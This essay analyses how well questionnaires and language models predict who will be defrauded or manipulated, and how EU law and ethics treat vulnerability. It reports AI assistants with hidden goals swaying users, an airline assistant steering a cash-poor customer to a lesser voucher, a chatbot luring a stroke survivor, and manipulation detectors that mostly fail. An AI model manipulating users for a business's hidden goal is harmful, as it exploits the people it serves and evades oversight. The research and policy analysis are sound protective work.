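As a group, impulsive or lonely people are defrauded at higher rates, but most of the surveys that found this measured people after the fraud. Predicting whether a particular person will be defrauded is harder. Psychologists have written several questionnaires for this purpose. *A Short Screening Measure of Contextual Vulnerability for Financial Exploitation* (Campbell and Lichtenberg, 2020) presents one designed for social workers, financial advisers and health staff who have little time.

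Researchers shortened a 17-question scale about the circumstances in which an older person makes financial decisions. *Financial Stressors and Resources Associated With Financial Exploitation* reports a test of the full version on 242 people, 78 of whom had been exploited. Its AUC was 0.82, meaning that a randomly chosen victim had an 82% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-victim. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, or 50%. But the victims answered after they had been exploited, and the exploitation itself may have raised their scores.

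*Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a long-running American survey. In 2018, some participants answered six questions about their awareness of their finances and how financially vulnerable they felt. In 2022, they reported whether they had been victims of fraud in the past five years. The researchers excluded anyone whose fraud came before 2018. That left 304 people with an average age of 62, and 19 of them (6.25%) reported a fraud.

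| Score in 2018 | People | Reported fraud in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 103 | 2 (1.9%) |
| Medium | 105 | 5 (4.8%) |
| High | 96 | 12 (12.5%) |

Each additional point on the 6-to-18 scale was associated with 62% higher odds of being defrauded. Age, sex, race, education and income did not predict fraud, but with only 19 victims, the study could have missed small or moderate effects. The AUC was 0.70, lower than in the backward-looking test. This may be because being defrauded raises people's scores, though the two tests also used different scales.

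Twelve of the 19 victims, or 63%, had high scores. With so few victims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Another 84 people had high scores but reported no fraud. Among people with low or medium scores, 97% reported no fraud, only slightly more than the 94% in the whole sample.

The survey also didn't define fraud, so some participants may have counted attempts that failed. It didn't record how much anyone lost, so these data can't show whether the scale is better or worse at finding people who lose their life savings.

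Other scales have even less evidence behind them. One used in Japan drew on interviews with four fraud victims, according to *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults*. *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability*, which used a scale of this kind, says its results predict vulnerability, "not victimization". Researchers often measure vulnerability instead because victims are rare and many don't report what happened, a difficulty that Weissberger, Engel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating the Hebrew version of the financial exploitation vulnerability scale*.

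### Predicting who will be swayed in a conversation

A questionnaire about money can't be used to predict what a particular AI agent will say. Shen and colleagues tried to predict the effect of individual conversations instead. They had 1,035 British and American adults ask GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as investing or loneliness. The assistant had a harmful hidden goal, a beneficial one or none, depending on the group. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat.

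Four language models then read each transcript, along with the participant's first rating, and predicted the second. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, so the best model accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Its predictions were off by 14 points on average. Beliefs moved by about 16 points on average, so predicting no change for every participant would have been nearly as accurate.

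Adding the participant's demographics and personality scores made almost no difference for three of the models and helped the fourth slightly. This gives little support to the idea that a profile could identify the most persuadable users before they start talking. Personality may still matter, since a transcript may already reveal much of what a profile contains.

Looking for manipulative language didn't work either. Of nine measures from existing tools that detect manipulation or rate persuasion, only a general rating of persuasiveness was related to how far beliefs moved, with a correlation of 0.14. A detector can therefore correctly identify that an agent is manipulating someone without indicating whether the manipulation is working.

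The four models are now old, and nobody had trained them for this task. A company with records of millions of conversations and what each customer did next could probably predict much better. But it would have to predict purchases or payments, which may be easier or harder to predict than slider responses.

### One in 20

Even a much more accurate test than these would be wrong about most of the people it flagged, because few people are defrauded in any given year. Suppose 5% of 10,000 people will be victims next year, close to the rate in surveys of older people. A hypothetical better test identifies 80% of the future victims and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. The table compares it with a test as accurate as the six-question scale, which identified 63% of victims and wrongly flagged 29% of everyone else.

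| | Invented test | As accurate as the six-question scale |
|---|---|---|
| Victims flagged | 400 | 315 |
| Victims missed | 100 | 185 |
| Others flagged | 950 | 2,755 |
| Total flagged | 1,350 | 3,070 |
| Share of those flagged who become victims | 30% | 10% |

The hypothetical test flags 400 of the 500 victims, but it also flags 950 of the 9,500 other people, so only 400 of its 1,350 flags (30%) are correct. The test is still useful because someone it flags is six times as likely as the average person to become a victim.

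How a bank should use the list depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If it capped transfers for everyone flagged, it would restrict 950 people who would not have been defrauded, or 2.4 for every victim it might protect. With the more realistic test, it would restrict nearly nine such people for every victim. Some of them would be unable to pay a builder or help a daughter with a deposit, and an older person could reasonably find it humiliating to need permission.

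A phone call to the wrong person does much less damage. Suppose a call costs $10 and prevents one in ten of the frauds that would otherwise happen. Calling the 1,350 people flagged would cost $13,500 and prevent 40 frauds, at about $340 each. Calling the other 8,650 would prevent ten more, at $8,650 each, so the list is clearly worth using. But if an automated message worked equally well and cost ten cents, preventing those ten extra frauds would cost under $90 each, and the bank might as well send it to everyone.

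A risk score is most useful for deciding who gets help that is too expensive to give to everyone and harmless to people who don't need it. Restrictions need better evidence than a score. For example, if a customer makes an unusual payment to a new account while on the phone to a stranger, a fraud may be happening now, and the bank can delay that one payment without treating the customer as incapable for a year.

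### The same list in a manipulator's hands

A list of people who are easy to defraud is valuable to fraudsters, who already trade lists of past victims. Suppose the 500 victims in the example would each pay $1,000 if pursued, and a human fraudster spends $100 on each attempt. Pursuing all 10,000 people would cost $1 million and bring in $500,000, a loss of $500,000. Pursuing only the 1,350 people on the invented test's list would cost $135,000 and bring in $400,000, so a fraudster who stole the list would make a profit of $265,000.

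A fraudster loses only $100 on each of the 950 false alarms, so a score that is too inaccurate to justify restrictions can still be accurate enough for fraud.

Scam agents make the list less valuable. At $1 per attempt, pursuing everyone earns $490,000, and sticking to the list earns only about $399,000.

A business with a hidden goal can use such information to decide what to say to a customer who is already in its chat window. Micklitz (2023) points out in *Digital Vulnerability* that machine learning can find hidden biases, insecurities and fears, even in people whom the law doesn't class as vulnerable. In a European Commission review cited in CIPL's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), 37% of consumers had the impression that a company knew about their vulnerabilities and used them commercially. An impression is weak evidence of what companies do, as CIPL, a data policy think tank,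 stresses.

An organization that scores people's vulnerability in order to protect them has to keep the scores from its own sales staff as well as from thieves. It is safer for a bank to ask customers whether they want extra checks, and record only the answer, than to keep a ranking of how gullible they are.

### Laws that protect named groups

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act already gives certain groups specific protection. It bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers effects as well as intentions, so a business can breach it without meaning to exploit anyone.

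The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports that the Commission's guidelines on the ban are not legally binding. The guidelines exclude "lawful persuasion" from the ban, which Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* describes as persuasion that is transparent, allows free and informed consent, and follows other relevant laws. An assistant with a hidden goal would struggle to meet the transparency condition.

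It is less clear whether the ban would cover the cases in which models have exploited customers in tests. The airline assistant, for example, steered a customer with little money towards a voucher worth $270 less than the refund. Being short of money might count as an economic situation, but losing $270 might not count as significant harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists severity, scale, cumulative effects, reversibility and the affected person's vulnerability as the guidelines' factors for the related ban on manipulative techniques. If regulators apply the same test here, an airline that did this to 100,000 people would be more likely to be found in breach than one that did it once. The article would be harder to apply to a customer who was anxious or had nobody to ask, since neither is obviously a matter of age, disability or social or economic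 situation.

Consumer law offers a second route. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, authorities normally judge a practice by its likely effect on an average consumer. If a practice targets people who are especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", authorities can judge it by its likely effect on those people instead.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace that directive. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) sets out the new wording, which covers disability, age, credulity, and "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A bereavement could meet this test, but ordinary loneliness or tiredness might not be grave enough. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, so the directive's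 wording still applies.

The best argument for naming groups is that an average can hide serious harm to a few people. For instance, a regulator who asked only about the average user could have found little wrong with "Big sis Billie". Naming groups also gives judges a clearer test, because a customer's age is easier to establish than whether she was in a weak position.

However, the named groups don't closely match the people who come to harm. Demographics are weak predictors of who falls victim to fraud, and the models that exploited customers targeted people in distress, which can affect anyone. Labelling a whole group as vulnerable can also do harm. If the law and the banks treat everyone over 65 that way, a healthy 66-year-old may face patronising checks while a recently divorced man of 45 gets no protection.

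That reply is a stronger argument against screening than against bans. A bank that screens by age has to guess which older people will be defrauded, but a regulator enforcing Article 5(1)(b) can look at what a system did to people with dementia without predicting whom it would harm next.

### Vulnerable people or vulnerable moments?

The bioethicist Florencia Luna objects to labels for a different reason. She argues that people have layers of vulnerability, which circumstances can add or remove. *Vulnerability in practice*, by Victor, Luna and colleagues, contrasts her view with that of research ethics committees, which traditionally treated vulnerability as inherent in a person or group. *'Vulnerability', an Interesting Concept for Public Health* applies Luna's view to older people, who on her account are not vulnerable simply because they are old.

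A layer is a disposition, meaning that it leads to harm only when something triggers it. Poor short-term memory may do a woman no harm for years, until a caller claims that she agreed to a payment yesterday. Protecting her therefore requires identifying possible triggers as well as the problem with her memory. Some layers also set off others. After his stroke, Thongbue Wongbandue relied more on Facebook for company, and he met "Big sis Billie" there. Luna recommends dealing first with layers that start such a cascade.

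Defining vulnerability by a person's circumstances fits the evidence on fraud better than using fixed groups, because how easy someone is to target can change from week to week. It also suggests remedies that don't involve changing the person, such as giving the bank a second person to call.

Protecting users according to their circumstances requires someone to know those circumstances. CIPL argues that a law based on people's changing vulnerability would push companies to continually collect data on their customers' health, finances and state of mind to find out whom they must not exploit. It calls this a "paradox" and wants regulators to define and prohibit unfair practices instead.

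The proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban harmful personalised pricing where the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that a customer is a minor or vulnerable, but it would not require traders to process extra data to find out. A company could therefore avoid liability by not checking. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option had included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the Act's article on advertising leaves this out.

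Chat assistants make it easier to establish whether a business knew a customer was vulnerable. If a customer types that money is very tight, the transcript records that the business was told. A rule against using such a disclosure to sell something would not require profiling. Regulators would still need access to the transcripts and the assistant's instructions, because software that looks for exploitation misses much of it.

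### Is everyone vulnerable?

Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, go further than Luna and describe digital vulnerability as a universal state. They call it architectural, relational and data-driven because a company builds the setting in which people choose, has a continuing relationship with each of them, and uses what it learns to adjust the setting. On this view, a confident 30-year-old lawyer is vulnerable too, because the company can keep testing designs until one works on her.

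In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) call on the EU to protect all users regardless of age, to ban designs that subordinate users to the provider's commercial interests, and to reverse the burden of proof, so that a business would have to show that its design doesn't exploit people. Reversing the burden makes particular sense when an agent has hidden goals, because the customer can't see its instructions.

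Experiments give some support to the view that everyone is vulnerable. AI agents with hidden goals swayed even participants whom the researchers had screened for illness, and nobody has found a type of person who is immune.

But if everyone is vulnerable, the word doesn't help a social worker with time for 20 visits a month decide whom to visit first. In *An Extrinsic Dispositional Account of Vulnerability*, Armstrong (2017) concludes on philosophical grounds that we should stop treating vulnerability as a universal condition and treat it only as something that depends on circumstances. Helberger and colleagues could answer that we can protect everyone and still give priority to the people most at risk, as we do with flu when we ventilate buildings for everyone but vaccinate old people first.

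Combining rules that protect everyone with extra help for some users seems right, and it removes much of the dispute over targeting. Bans on manipulative conduct should cover everyone, since a dishonest sales pitch is unacceptable even when it is aimed at a lawyer. Visits, phone calls and full refunds cost money, so they have to go to some people before others. British banks, for example, waive the deduction from refunds for vulnerable customers. The OECD's *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* (2023) takes this combined approach, finding that most, if not all, consumers may be vulnerable online while still proposing measures for specific groups.

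### Who gets sympathy

Decisions about whom to help first also depend on whom people regard as a proper victim. In a 1986 essay, the Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie described the "ideal victim", the person most readily seen as a victim when a crime happens. In his example, a big man hits an old woman on the head to steal her bag as she goes home in daylight from looking after her sick sister. She is weak, she was doing something respectable, nobody can blame her for being there, and the offender is big, bad and a stranger. Christie argued that such people get most of the sympathy, although others, such as young men hurt in bar fights, are victims more often.

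Most victims of manipulation fail several of Christie's conditions for an ideal victim. They talked to the offender, often for weeks, and sent the money themselves. Some hoped to get rich. When an agent has a hidden goal, there is no obvious villain, as when a customer buys the wrong insurance through a company's chat window. A retired widow who loses her savings to a foreign gang comes closest to the ideal. This may help explain why reports on fraud so often lead with older people, even though Americans in their forties complain to the FBI more often per head than older Americans do.

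*No laughing matter* (2015), by the criminologist Cassandra Cross, draws on interviews with 85 older people in Queensland who had received fraudulent emails. They tended to describe fraud victims as greedy and gullible, and jokes about victims reinforced this view. Cross argues that this isolates victims and makes it harder for them to tell anyone what happened.

Blaming victims also makes survey data less accurate. If ashamed victims answer "no" when asked about fraud, researchers count them as people who resisted, and any score built on the answers will reflect the traits of victims who are willing to talk.

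### Does studying victims excuse offenders?

Research on victims' traits can lead readers to blame the victims. A study that surveys 11,000 people about their impulsiveness but collects no data on the fraudsters can show whether impulsiveness matters, but not how much the fraudsters' tactics do. Readers may then conclude that impulsive people should control themselves.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, sees this happening in legislation. The author, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, complains that the proposed act leaves people to protect themselves against practices that companies design, test and profit from. For addictive features, including certain AI interactions, the act mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it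 would disrupt business models. Yet among respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that people opt in to such features.

The experiments that varied the design suggest the complaint is fair. The choice of model affected the risk from a compromised agent far more than the user's expertise did, and a hidden goal affected people's decisions more than low self-esteem did. In both cases, developers and businesses control the larger factor and can change it for every user at once.

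Researchers can still study victims, since explaining why a fraud worked on someone doesn't make it their fault. The research can also add to a designer's responsibility. If a company knows that some of its users are confused about what is real, it can no longer say that its chatbot's invitation to visit was obviously a game.
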